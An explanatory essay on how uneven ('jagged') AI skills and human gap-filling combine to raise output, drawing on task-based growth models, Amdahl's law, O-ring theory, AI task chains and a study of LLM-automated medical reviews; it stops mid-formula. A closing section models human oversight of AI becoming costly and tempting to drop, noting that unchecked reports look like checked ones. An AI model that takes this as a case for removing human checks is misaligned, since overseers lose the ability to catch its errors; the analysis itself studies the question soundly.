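# How uneven AI skills and human gap-filling combine to produce transformative output

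## Uneven AI skills, tasks and weak links

Jagged AI is artificial intelligence whose skill is very uneven across tasks that people find similarly hard. A model may beat specialists at one step of a job and fail at the next, which a trainee could manage. Human gap-filling means people doing, correcting or joining up the parts of the job that the AI does badly. Economists and AI researchers study how much people and jagged AI can produce together. AI might speed up economic growth or scientific research several times over, but it is unclear whether that can happen while part of the work still waits for a person.

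In medicine, researchers writing a systematic review collect every study on a question, discard those that do not qualify, copy the relevant numbers from the rest and pool them into one estimate. Cochrane, an international research network, publishes the most respected reviews, and a single one often takes more than a year. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, a team that includes Christian Cao, a medical student at the University of Toronto, gave the most laborious steps to otto-SR, a system that runs on a language model. Across 32,357 citations, otto-SR identified 96.7% of the studies that belonged in the reviews, while graduate-level researchers identified 81.7%. The two were about equally good at rejecting studies that did not belong. The system also copied 93.1% of the data points correctly, compared with 79.7% for the people. The team then ran it on a whole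 issue of 12 Cochrane reviews, where it found 114 eligible studies; the original reviewers had found 64. The run took two days and replaced about 12 work-years, though *Why can’t epidemiology be automated (yet)?* points out that the 12-year figure assumes one year per review.

otto-SR could not email a study's authors for unpublished data or open supplementary files, both of which human reviewers routinely do. In *The Shape of AI*, published on One Useful Thing, Wharton professor Ethan Mollick attributes less than 1% of the errors to these gaps. They still rule out full automation, because someone who knows how research is done has to step in. The study dates from 2025 and used GPT-4.1, which is now an old model, so these gaps may well have closed.

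Other gaps were larger. Price (2025), in *AI Slashes Time to Produce Gold-Standard Medical Reviews*, quotes a complaint that Justin Clark of Bond University made to *Nature*, that the system "only does two of the big tasks of a review". It did not design the review, search for studies, judge their risk of bias, analyse the data or write the review. A later version of the study added the bias judgements, with near-perfect agreement on two standard checklists and weaker agreement on a third. Writing looks harder to automate. *Closing the screening gap but not the writing gap*, a separate test on liver disease, found that language models screened articles very well but produced suboptimal manuscripts. So "12 work-years in two days" describes the steps the AI took over. The speed-up for a whole review depends on how much of the job those steps make up and how long the remaining steps take.

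### The jagged frontier

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) introduced the phrase that gave jagged AI its name. It appeared first as a Harvard Business School working paper in September 2023 and later as a journal article. In the study, management consultants worked with GPT-4. Two tasks could look equally hard to a consultant, yet AI help improved the work on one and worsened it on the other. The frontier is the line between those tasks, and it is jagged because it does not follow human ideas of difficulty. Mollick, a co-author, pictured it as an invisible wall around a centre, with harder tasks farther out. In his example, quoted by the media-industry site NAB Amplify, a sonnet and a poem of exactly 50 words seem equally far out but fall on different sides of the wall.

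In July 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used the term "jagged intelligence" to describe models that solved complex mathematics problems but answered incorrectly when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. O'Toole (2026), who traced the term in *Phrase*, thinks the Harvard paper probably inspired it. Examples like these go out of date within months, but users still cannot easily tell which tasks a model can do well. Models pick up abilities that their developers never planned, and their wrong answers read as smoothly as their right ones. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that even experienced consultants doing familiar kinds of work relied on the AI when they should have checked it.

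Jaggedness only makes sense relative to human performance, because people are uneven too and a model with the same pattern of strengths would not seem odd. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures it against human scores. Each task's result is the model's score minus the human average, divided by the human standard deviation and capped at three in either direction. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these results across tasks, so a model whose result is the same on every task scores zero, however far above or below people it is. In the paper's worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in competition mathematics and 1.02 below it in visual puzzles, for an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47 above the average, and the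 index fell to 0.91.

Two tasks are far too few to show a trend, and the authors offer the figures only as an illustration. The cap also hides differences between tasks that matter for output. Once a model passes three standard deviations on every task, the index is zero, even if the model does one task a thousand times faster than a person and another only twice as fast.

Colleagues can often cover for each other's weak spots, but copies of an AI model all share the same ones. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) builds this into an economic model of firms, in which a well-sorted human team can beat an AI that is more competent than the team's members. It calls the team's combined skill "mosaic intelligence". So a thousand more copies of otto-SR would not have obtained any more unpublished datasets, though a research assistant might have.

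### Tasks, automation and the elasticity of substitution

To work out how much output uneven skills produce, economists break work into tasks. A task is one of the pieces of work that together make an output, such as screening articles or writing to authors. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes this approach as the dominant way of analysing automation. Machines displace workers from some tasks, and new tasks emerge in which people hold the advantage.

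In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) define automation as the switch from labour to capital in producing a task. It happens when a dollar spent on machines yields at least as much of the task as a dollar spent on wages. Unlike the account in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, their model keeps the list of tasks fixed. Farmers, for example, first tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Jones and Tonetti treat each of these as a new way of doing the same task.

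The tasks then combine into total output through this formula:

Y = (Σ αᵢ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, Yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done, and αᵢ is the weight of that task, with the weights adding up to one. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, a firm that minimizes its costs will use about σ% more of it relative to the other.

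The formula is a kind of average. It raises the amount of each task to a power, takes the weighted sum, and undoes the power. When σ is below 1, the power is negative, so a task done in very large quantity adds almost nothing to the sum and a scarce task dominates it. Every task is then essential, and a weak link is an essential task whose low output holds back the whole. When σ is above 1, the power is positive and abundant tasks dominate. The tasks are then substitutable, meaning plenty of one can make up for a shortage of another. When σ is exactly 1, the formula is undefined, and economists use its limit, a weighted geometric average.

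In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines and people are perfect substitutes within a task. Either can screen an article, for example, and the firm picks whichever is cheaper. But when σ is below 1, the tasks themselves are poor substitutes for each other, and no amount of screening makes up for missing data. Evidence that AI can replace the reviewer at screening is therefore only weak evidence that it can replace the reviewer entirely.

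A small example shows how much σ matters. Suppose that a job consists of equally weighted tasks and that AI makes half of them 10 times more productive. The people doing the other half work as before, and nobody changes roles. The last column instead assumes that AI can do an unlimited amount of its half.

| σ | Output if AI does its half 10 times over | Output if AI does its half without limit |
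|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.0 times | 1.0 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 times | no limit |
| Perfect substitutes | 5.5 times | no limit |

The same technical advance adds nothing to output at the top of the table but raises it more than fivefold at the bottom. At σ = 0.5, going from "ten times better" to "infinitely better" adds only a tenth to output. Jones and Tonetti take σ for the economy to be well below 1, which corresponds to the upper rows. Charles Jones observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that a desktop computer today has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. Somebody still has to decide which calculation to run. Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model has the same weak-link logic.

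### Amdahl's law and Baumol's cost disease

Amdahl (1967) described this problem in computing. He observed that about 40% of the instructions computers executed went on data housekeeping, which has to run one step after another. A specialised machine might halve that share but would hardly cut it to a third. However many processors shared the remaining work, the whole could therefore run at most five to seven times faster. Under Amdahl's law, if a fraction p of the time becomes s times faster, the whole becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. In *Retrospective on Amdahl’s Law in the Multicore Era*, Hill and Marty (2017) give the case of a program that spends 75% of its time in one function. Even if that function became infinitely fast, the program would run only four times faster. For the earlier example, with half the time sped up tenfold, the formula gives 1.8. This matches the table's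 row for σ = 0.5, but for a different reason. Amdahl's steps cannot substitute for one another at all, but the time saved on the fast steps goes to the slow ones, whereas nobody in the table could change posts. Critics later objected that the law assumes a fixed problem size, when people with faster machines tend to take on bigger problems, in which the slow part takes a smaller share of the time. Users of AI may likewise choose projects that suit it.

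William Baumol's version, set out the same year in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, concerns wages and prices. A Schubert quartet takes four players as long to perform as it did in the nineteenth century. Musicians' pay has nonetheless risen, because concert halls compete for workers with industries in which each worker produces more every year. Costs therefore rise in the activities that do not improve, and money and workers shift towards them. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Society still grows richer and can afford its concerts, but growth slows towards the pace of the stagnant activities. Jones (2025) applies this to AI, arguing that growth is limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve". The worked example shows the same effect at σ = 0.5. If each task is paid what it adds at the margin, the automated half's share of total cost falls from 50% to 9% after its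 tenfold improvement, and the people in the other half collect the remaining 91%. At σ = 2, the automated half's share rises to 76% instead.

### Where the weak links come from

The formula doesn't explain why a task stays slow, but Mollick gives some reasons in One Useful Thing. Sometimes the AI lacks the skill; examples from late 2025 include reading medical images and pushing back at a patient as a therapist would. Other bottlenecks are unrelated to skill. AI might find good drug candidates ten times faster, but clinical trials need patients, who take time to recruit, dose and monitor, and the American drug regulator requires human review of the application. The bottleneck then moves from discovering drugs to approving them. Still others, like the emails to study authors, are rare cases in a job that the AI otherwise does very well.

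Bottlenecks sometimes disappear abruptly because people concentrate their effort on them. Mollick calls such a bottleneck a "reverse salient", a term he borrows from Thomas Hughes, a historian who noticed that the early electrical industry kept stalling on a single technical or social problem. In a recent case, models could for over a year summarise a book well enough for a presentation, but they had to build each slide by writing code, and the slides were dull. Then Google released Nano Banana Pro, an image model that could draw a whole slide with legible text, and the older skill at summarising suddenly became useful for making presentations.

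We would expect this from weak links. In the worked example at σ = 0.5, moving another tenth of the tasks into the fast group raises output from 1.8 to 2.2 times its starting level, which is more than AI would achieve by becoming infinitely good at the half of the tasks it already does.

Mollick reports the writer Tomas Pueyo's view that AI's unevenness will matter only temporarily. Pueyo argues that human ability is more or less fixed while AI's is growing, so even AI's worst skill will eventually pass the human level. Mollick doubts this because language models do not learn permanently from new tasks, and if that proves hard to fix, they may never cover everything people do. Mathematics has gone from a notorious weakness to a strength since 2023, which gives Pueyo some support. But his argument applies only to bottlenecks caused by a lack of skill. Even if a model judged drugs better than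 any regulator, approval would still have to wait for the trial, and a person would have to sign it unless the law changed.

### How fast counts as fast

Transformative output means production or research growing several times faster than its historical rate. Jones puts the American economy's historical rate at roughly 2% a year, which has held for 150 years. Output doubles every 35 years at 2% growth and about every seven years at 10%. A takeoff is the period in which AI speeds up growth, or AI progress itself, from its historical rate to a much faster one.

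A jump in the level of output can look like a takeoff while it is happening. If the 1.8-fold gain from the worked example is spread over thirty years, it adds about 2 percentage points to annual growth, which few people would call transformative. If it happens over ten years, it adds about 6 points, but only for those ten years. Growth stays fast only if new tasks keep being automated or no human tasks remain to hold output back.

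Forecasters often track AI progress by the time horizon, a measure that the evaluation group METR made popular. A model with an eight-hour time horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person eight hours. Because the measure combines results from many tasks into one number, it can rise quickly while a particular weakness remains.

How soon and how sharply a takeoff could happen depends on σ and on how fast machines take over the remaining tasks. Where people stay in the loop is a separate question, since some may remain because AI lacks a skill and others because a law or a customer requires them. One of their jobs is oversight, which means checking, directing or approving what AI does, with the power to stop it. In the Cochrane study, two people reviewed every discrepancy in the system's results. Jones warns that weak links, which slow the benefits of AI, may speed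 up its dangers, because damage to a single link can bring down a whole chain. Yet task models treat checking like any other task, so a firm will give it to a machine once the machine is cheaper. It is an open question whether human oversight would continue after that or last only while AI is bad at checking.

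## Theory: how much people add by filling the gaps

### The human ceiling

The human ceiling is the most that people and AI can produce together when AI output is unlimited on the automated tasks and people do the rest. It depends on σ, the automated share of tasks (a), and what happens to the people whose tasks AI has taken over. In the earlier example, with σ = 0.5, half the tasks automated and nobody changing roles, the ceiling was twice the original output.

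Workers start out spread evenly over many equal tasks and do one unit of each, so total output is one. AI then takes over a share a of the tasks and does an unlimited amount of each. When σ is below 1, the exponent in the output formula, (σ−1)/σ, is negative, so tasks done in unlimited amounts add nothing to the sum. Only the human tasks remain in it, and they make up a share 1 − a of all tasks.

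Suppose first that the freed workers stay put and contribute nothing further. Each human task still gets one unit, so the sum is simply 1 − a, and undoing the power gives

Output = (1 − a)^(−σ/(1−σ))

Now suppose that the freed workers move to the remaining tasks and are as good at them as the people already there. The whole workforce is now concentrated on a share 1 − a of the tasks, so each gets 1/(1 − a) units. Since the automated tasks no longer matter, output grows by that same factor:

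Output = (1 − a)^(−σ/(1−σ)) × 1/(1 − a) = (1 − a)^(−1/(1−σ))

| Automated share | Freed workers | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | stay put | 1 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 50% | move | 2 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 90% | stay put | 1 | 2.7 | 10 |
| 90% | move | 10 | 26.8 | 100 |
| 99% | stay put | 1 | 7.2 | 100 |
| 99% | move | 100 | 720 | 10,000 |

At σ = 0, the figures for workers who move match Amdahl's law with an unlimited speed-up. At σ = 0.3 and 90% automation, the same AI raises output 2.7 times if people stay put and 26.8 times if they move. Spread over thirty years, those gains would add about 3% a year to output in the first case and about 12% in the second, so whether there is a takeoff could depend on how easily people change jobs.

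Automating the last few tasks raises the ceiling far more than automating the first few. At σ = 0.3, automating half of the tasks multiplies the ceiling by 2.7, and each time half of the remaining tasks are automated, it grows by the same factor. Going from 90% to 99% automation therefore multiplies the ceiling by as much as going from zero to 90%. If AI could do every task, there would be no human ceiling.

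### Why output may stay below the ceiling

The larger figures rest on some generous assumptions, most obviously that freed workers are immediately as productive at the remaining tasks as the people already doing them. If they are only half as productive, the 26.8-fold gain falls to 14.8. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) goes further and fixes how much labour each worker has for each task, so freed workers can't move to other tasks. Some of the freed time may not go into work. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) describes workers who finish the same tasks with less effort and take the time saved as leisure on the job. They are better off, but the gain doesn't appear in productivity statistics.

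The remaining tasks may also be the hard ones. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation can leave people with difficult monitoring and intervention work, and *The Last Human Gate* (2026) adds that we can't tell from a success rate on routine cases whether the leftover cases take more work than average. The derivation assumed equal tasks, so when tasks differ, a has to be the share of working hours, not the share of tasks. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks, but these took only 70% of the hours. The ceiling at σ = 0.3 is then 5.6 times the starting level, about a fifth of the ceiling calculated with a = 90%.

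Finally, AI output is never unlimited. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) uses the ceiling to study whether AI research could speed itself up, measuring AI labour in units of human researchers. Because people and AI are interchangeable within an automated task, total research capacity cannot exceed the number of people plus the number of AI researcher-equivalents, whatever the automated share. If AI supplies nine times as much labour as the people do, automating 90% of the tasks raises output tenfold. Raising output 26.4-fold, close to the ceiling, takes about ninety times as much labour as the people supply. A firm that has just automated a task may therefore be a long way from the ceiling, though automated tasks tend to become more abundant over time. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster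 than labour at the task level.

### When AI can work around its gaps

When tasks are substitutable, however, human work no longer caps output, because an unlimited amount of any single task makes total output unlimited, however small the automated share. For a more realistic comparison with limited improvements, suppose AI does a tenth of the tasks and produces a thousand times as much of each, while people do the rest as before. Output rises by 11% if σ = 0.5, and to 16.5 times its original level if σ = 2.

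In practice, the AI's strengths have to make up for its weaknesses. A model with poor judgement about which design will work can build a hundred designs and test them all, if testing is cheap. otto-SR could not request unpublished data. If forty other trials had measured the same outcome, it might make up for this by finding those trials more reliably, but if the unpublished data came from the only large trial, nothing else would replace them. Two tasks can substitute for each other in one project and both be essential in the next, so a single σ for the whole economy is at best a rough average.

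People can keep some work even when firms work around the tasks AI does badly. In the model of *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), data make machines steadily more productive at the tasks they already do. When tasks are poor substitutes, people are crowded into fewer and fewer tasks, which in the long run exactly cancels the wage gains. When tasks are substitutable enough, automation can stop before it reaches every task, and wages keep growing. Presumably firms have less reason to automate an awkward task when they can use more of an easy one instead. So people may keep some work under the same conditions in which their gap-filling is least needed.

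### O-rings and the quality of work

An hour of work counts the same in these formulas whether it is done well or badly. In Kremer (1993), *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, quality is the whole point. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because the temperature at launch made one of them, the O-rings, malfunction. Leaving out machinery, Kremer's formula for a firm with n tasks is

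Output = n × B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

B is output per worker if everyone performs perfectly. Each q is the share of the product's value that survives one task. A q of 0.95 could describe a worker who ruins the product one time in 20, or one who always takes 5% off its value. With ten tasks at 0.95 each, the product keeps 60% of its value on average. At 0.99 it keeps 90%. This small difference in skill raises output by about half, and Kremer offers this as one reason why pay differs so much between rich and poor countries. Hiring more workers doesn't make up for lower skill, so a restaurant cannot replace one good chef with two mediocre ones.

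Since the qualities multiply, a good worker is worth most to a firm whose other workers are also good. The economist David Autor extended the idea to machines in 2015. In a passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), he argues that making some steps cheaper or more reliable "increases the value of the remaining human links in the production chain".

Kremer also considers work done in sequence, where a late mistake destroys more value than an early one. Firms therefore put their most reliable workers at the end. In Rembrandt's workshop, for example, one assistant would prepare the canvas, another would paint most of a figure, and Rembrandt would add the face and hands if the result was acceptable. On this reasoning, people will do the final step in teams that mix people and AI for as long as they are more reliable than the AI.

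*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds the worker's time to Kremer's model. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the economist Alex Imas goes through the algebra. A worker divides a fixed number of hours among n tasks, and the quality of each task is proportional to the time it gets. After a machine takes over k tasks, each remaining task gets 1/(n − k) of the hours, up from 1/n.

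Suppose a job has four tasks, and the quality of each is 1 when the worker splits the day evenly among them. Output is the product of the four qualities, 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. The table shows what happens as machines take over tasks, both when their quality matches the worker's original quality and when it is a fifth lower.

| Tasks automated | Quality of each human task | Output, machine quality 1 | Output, machine quality 0.8 |
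|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 2.37 | 1.90 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.56 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 2.05 |
| 4 | no human tasks | 1 | 0.41 |

Even a machine that is clearly worse than the worker raises output, because the time it frees adds more than its lower quality takes away. Full automation, however, returns output to its original level or lower. Most of the gain comes from people concentrating on the tasks that remain.

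With the same numbers, automation comes in bundles. Suppose the machines are as good as the worker and each costs 1.4 units of output to rent. The first machine adds 1.37, so a firm that rents only one loses money. The second adds 1.63, so renting both leaves 4 − 2.8 = 1.2, which is better than the original 1. A third adds nothing. The firm should therefore rent two machines or none. At this price it rents none when machine quality is 0.97 and two when it is 0.98, so a tiny improvement in the technology can lead the firm to automate half the job at once.

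*Workflows and Automation*, by the economist Philip Trammell, gives a different reason for bundling. Doing one task often makes people better at related ones. When AI can do only the first few tasks in such a cluster, output hardly changes, because workers keep doing some of them by hand to stay good at the rest. The gains come once AI can do the whole cluster and workers no longer need the practice. A pilot study that automates one task could therefore find no gain even if automating five would raise output.

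Pay can rise for the same reason that output does. After the rent on two machines, the job yields 1.2 instead of 1, or 3 if the machines cost 0.5 each. Firms that compete for workers will have to pass some of that gain on to them. But higher pay for each worker does not mean more jobs. Imas gives the example of ten workers who each make one calculator a day. If each learns to make ten a day and customers still want only ten in total, nine workers lose their jobs. If lower prices make customers buy far more calculators, the firm may hire more workers.

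The rise in pay also lasts only while some tasks remain for people. Imas gives the example of a task that costs $10 million to automate. If the worker has nineteen other tasks, the firm still has to pay them, but if this was the last one, the firm saves the entire wage. Imas therefore worries more about truck drivers, whose work is mostly one task, than about consultants, who have seven or eight. A reader commenting on the article predicted that office workers would become more and more valuable and then suddenly lose that value.

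The fourfold gain in the table assumes that quality doubles whenever time doubles, without limit, so it should not be read as a forecast. In Kremer's version, no task can be better than perfect. If four tasks each start at 0.95, and the worker has time to make two of them perfect while machines do the other two at 0.95, output rises by only 11%. A surgeon with twice as long for each operation would probably not get results twice as good. In jobs like that, the freed time is better spent on more patients, so the gain again depends on the human ceiling and on whether people can move to the scarce work.

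### Chains of AI tasks

In the models so far, the order of the tasks makes no difference. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) studies a firm that has to complete tasks in a fixed sequence. A person can do a task by hand, or let AI do it and check the result. If several AI tasks come one after another, AI can also do them as a chain, passing its work straight from one to the next, and a person checks only the last. For example, a data scientist might define a business question, let AI fetch the data, analyse them and draft a report, and then check only the report before presenting it.

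Suppose one attempt at a task takes a person t minutes of prompting and checking, and AI succeeds with probability q. The person repeats the attempt until it works, which takes t/q minutes on average. If AI does a chain of tasks and the person checks only the final one, the expected time is the checking time of that task divided by the product of all the success rates. Each extra task makes failure more likely, as in the O-ring model, but adds no extra check.

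The paper's main example has three tasks. The costs are in units of working time, which we can read as minutes.

| Task | By hand | One AI attempt with a check | AI success rate | Expected time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If the firm decides on each task separately, a person does tasks 1 and 2, AI does task 3, and the total is 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three in a chain, it succeeds about one time in four, and the person needs 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6 minutes on average. AI does task 2 even though a person would be nearly twice as fast at it, because stopping the chain for the person would add more time than the failures do.

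The result depends heavily on the final check. Demirer and colleagues assume that a check takes the same time however long the chain is and that it catches every failure. They note that the argument still holds if longer chains take longer to check, as long as the extra checking takes less time than the added task would on its own, but they do not model a checker who misses failures. In this example about three attempts in four fail, so if the checker missed one bad result in ten, more than a fifth of the results the firm accepted would be wrong.

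A task that AI does poorly can split a chain of AI tasks in two. Filling that gap then takes more human time than the task itself, because the second chain needs its own check. Take five tasks in a row, each with a 95% success rate and a four-minute check. One chain covers them all with a single check and takes 5.2 minutes of human time. If the success rate on the middle task drops to 10%, and a person can do that task in six minutes, the firm's best plan is to run two short chains with the person in between, which takes 14.9 minutes. Six of the added minutes are for the task itself, and nearly four are for the second check.

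Progress on a weak task may also have no effect for a long time. In the five-task example, raising the success rate on the middle task from 10% to 30% changes nothing, because a person still does it. At about 33% the firm switches to a single chain, and from then on each improvement saves human time. Demirer and colleagues call these switching points reorganisation thresholds. They compare this to steam and electricity, which brought modest gains until firms rebuilt production around them. A rising time horizon might likewise have little effect on a firm's output for a year and then a large one within months.

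The arrangement of the tasks matters as well as their number. In another of the paper's examples, a job has two tasks that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the two kinds alternate, using AI saves no time, and the job takes 28 minutes. If the two that AI does fairly well are next to each other, AI does both in a chain and the job takes 24.2 minutes. Counting exposed tasks would give both versions a score of 50%. In an earlier version of the paper, Demirer and colleagues contrast lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer can hand over background research, slides and examples as one block of preparation. A tutor needs the same things in the middle of a conversation with a student, so little of the work can be chained.

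To measure this, the paper defines a fragmentation index, the expected cost of a simple plan for someone who knows in advance which AI attempts will succeed. When doing any task by hand takes at least as long as a check, the order of the tasks affects the index only through the success rates of neighbouring pairs, multiplied within each pair and then added up. The higher this total, the less fragmented the work. Under the same condition, the index lies between a quarter and five quarters of the true minimum cost; without it, the lower bound drops to an eighth. This range is wide, but firms can calculate the index without solving the whole planning problem.

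Handing work from one person to another also takes time. A university could pay someone less than a professor to wipe the board, but finding that person mid-lecture would waste more than it saved. Jobs therefore combine tasks that need little skill with tasks that need a lot. AI could make jobs broader, because workers need less skill for the tasks it absorbs, or narrower, because it can write the notes a colleague needs to take over the work. Demirer and colleagues do not predict which will happen. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* weighs similar trade-offs and finds that automation splits a job when the machine has standardised interfaces, but can widen it when running the machine requires the worker's knowledge of the context.

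Within each of these firms σ is zero, because tasks have to be done in fixed proportions. But firms differ in how well they can use AI, and as AI gets cheaper to manage, production shifts towards those that use it well. Under fairly strict assumptions, the whole economy then behaves as if it had a single σ between 0 and 1, like the one in the growth models. The theory does not determine where in that range σ lies.

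### Do AI tasks cluster in real work?

Demirer and colleagues tested the chain model on two collections of tasks. O*NET, an American database, lists about 18,000 tasks in more than 850 occupations. It does not record their order, so the researchers asked GPT-5-mini to order them. The Process Classification Framework covers 13,482 steps in 525 groups of business processes such as procurement, and practitioners recorded their order. To identify which tasks people actually do with AI, the researchers used labels from a study of millions of conversations with Anthropic's Claude. The labels were made for O*NET, so the researchers transferred them to the business steps by matching similar descriptions, and lost many of them in doing so. In the end, 13% of the O*NET tasks and 4% of the business steps were labeled as done with AI.

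If firms use chains, AI tasks should be next to each other more often than by chance, and they are. The average run of AI tasks was 1.45 tasks long in O*NET and 1.16 in the business processes, both longer than in 1,000 random shuffles. Still, an average of 1.45 means that most runs were a single task.

The model also predicts that the same kind of task is more likely to go to AI when neighbouring tasks do. To test this, the researchers compared similar O*NET tasks in different occupations. An AI neighbour on either side raised the chance of AI use by 11 percentage points in the simplest comparison on the full sample, and by 4 to 6 points after they allowed for the type of occupation or task. Tasks two places away had no clear effect. This fits with short chains, but there are simpler explanations, such as that someone who already has a chatbot open for one task may keep using it for the next.

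The evidence on fragmentation is mixed. Among business processes with the same share of exposed steps, those where the steps were more scattered used AI less. A rise of one standard deviation in the fragmentation measure went with a fall of 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations in AI use. In O*NET, the estimates had the predicted sign but were too small to distinguish from zero. The February 2026 version of the paper had reported a substantial effect across occupations, but the October version did not. Demirer and colleagues argue that the business data are the better test because people who do the work recorded the order of the steps. Their argument is reasonable, but the business data also have the weaker AI labels.

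All of these results are associations, since nobody rearranged a job to see whether AI use changed. The labels date from 2025 and describe conversations with a chatbot. Agents that work for hours without a check should produce much longer chains. The data therefore support the basic idea that neighbours matter, but provide little evidence about how long chains are now.

### Can people and AI combine partial solutions?

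People can fill the gaps in AI's skills only if their contributions can be combined with AI's. Ide and Talamàs (2026) build their model in *The Turing Valley* around this condition. Each problem requires two kinds of knowledge. AI is better than people at one kind and worse at the other, and the only way to find out who can solve a problem is to ask. In what they call superadditive communication, people and AI can combine partial solutions, each supplying knowledge the other lacks. In additive communication, they can pass on only complete solutions, so a team solves only the problems that one of its members could have solved alone.

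People add much more when they and AI can combine partial solutions than when they can only exchange complete ones. Suppose that people have enough of the first kind of knowledge for 10% of problems and enough of the second for 90%, while AI has enough of the first for 90% and enough of the second for 40%. Suppose also that the two requirements are independent. AI alone then solves 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of problems, and people alone solve 9%. If the two can only exchange complete solutions, together they solve 41%, so people add 5 percentage points to what AI solves alone. If they can combine partial solutions, they solve 81%, and people add 45 points.

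The table shows how pay changes under the model's formulas when AI improves from 40% to 80% at its weak skill. It measures pay in solved problems per worker and assumes that giving help takes half as long as attempting a problem.

| AI's weak skill | AI alone solves | Team solves, complete solutions only | Pay | Team solves, partial solutions combined | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 36% | 41% | 0.25 | 81% | 1.41 |
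| 80% | 72% | 73% | 0.40 | 81% | 0.64 |

When people and AI can combine partial solutions, improving the AI's weak skill more than halves people's pay. People were already covering that skill, so the team solves no more problems, and a person can now help only 32% of the time when the AI gets stuck, down from 70%. When only complete solutions count, people can rarely help a stuck AI, and it makes more sense for them to try each problem first and ask the AI when they fail. A better AI then makes them more productive, and about two people share the cost of each machine.

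Ide and Talamàs prove these results more generally. Wherever people and AI work together, improving the AI's strong skill raises labour income, whether or not partial solutions combine. Improving its weak skill always lowers labour income if partial solutions combine. If they don't, the effect can go either way, and it is positive when the AI is far enough ahead of people in its strong skill. Under some conditions, the AI that maximises labour income is jagged, perfect where people are weak and useless where they are strong. However, total output rises with every improvement in AI, so keeping AI jagged to support wages would mean a smaller economy.

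Nobody yet knows which case is more common. Ide and Talamàs cite studies in which people and AI together did better than either alone at tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, but those studies did not establish whether the teams solved problems that neither member could have solved. Ide and Talamàs also point out that ordinary task models resemble the case in which partial solutions combine. The human ceiling also assumes that partial solutions combine, because people must be able to do their share of the tasks without redoing the AI's.

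This is often realistic. A research assistant can get a missing number from a study's author and type it into the table otto-SR filled in. It is less realistic for a long computer program with a mistake somewhere in its design. Whoever repairs it must first understand what the AI built, and may find it quicker to start again.

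## Theory: what happens to the job of overseeing AI

### When oversight becomes the weak link

Suppose that oversight accounts for 5% of the cost of a product, that σ is 0.5, and that AI makes everything else 10 times more productive while the overseers work as before. With σ at 0.5, the output formula simplifies to

Output = 1 / (0.05/1 + 0.95/10) = 1/0.145 = 6.9

Oversight now takes 0.05/0.145, or about 34%, of the total time. Making the overseers ten times faster would now add 45% to output, compared with about 5% at the start.

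| Productivity of everything else | Output | Oversight's share of cost | Gain from making oversight 10 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (before AI) | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 6.9 | 34% | 45% |
| 100 | 16.8 | 84% | 310% |

The overseers are as good at their job in the last row as in the first, but the rest of the work now outpaces them. If nobody joins them, output can never pass 20 times its starting level.

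If each task is paid what it adds to output at the margin, overseers' real pay rises about 48-fold in the middle row, while real pay for the rest of the work rises nearly fivefold. This gap would attract people to overseeing. If people still did all the other work and could switch without losing any skill, 14% of them would end up overseeing, and output would rise 8.1-fold instead of 6.9-fold.

The same scarcity makes it more tempting to replace the overseers or do without them. Dropping oversight would have saved a firm 5% of its costs before and would save a third now. Under the formula, the firm would produce nothing without oversight, because every task is essential when σ is below 1. In practice, the firm can sell unchecked reports until somebody finds a mistake, because they look just like checked ones. All of this depends on σ being low. At σ = 2, the same tenfold improvement would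 cut oversight's share of cost from 5% to under 2%.

### Checked and unchecked output

*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, models firms that can skip the check. Its authors divide work by whether anyone can measure the result. In measurable work, numbers capture quality well enough for AI to learn the job, however prestigious it is. Non-measurable work is the rest, mainly steering AI and checking things that no metric captures. People split a fixed amount of time four ways:

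1 = measurable work + non-measurable work + education + practice

Practice here means work done to learn, such as a mock trial. An hour of checking therefore has to come out of something else. The two kinds of work combine into effective labour:

Effective labour = (S × N)^(1−α) × (M + v × A)^α

N is the time people spend on non-measurable work, and S is their stock of experience, so an expert's hour counts for more than a novice's. M is the time they spend on measurable work, A is the amount of AI labour, and α is the weight of measurable work. AI can replace people in measurable work, hence the plus sign, but only the share v that people can affordably check counts towards output. A check is affordable if

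w × t / S < B

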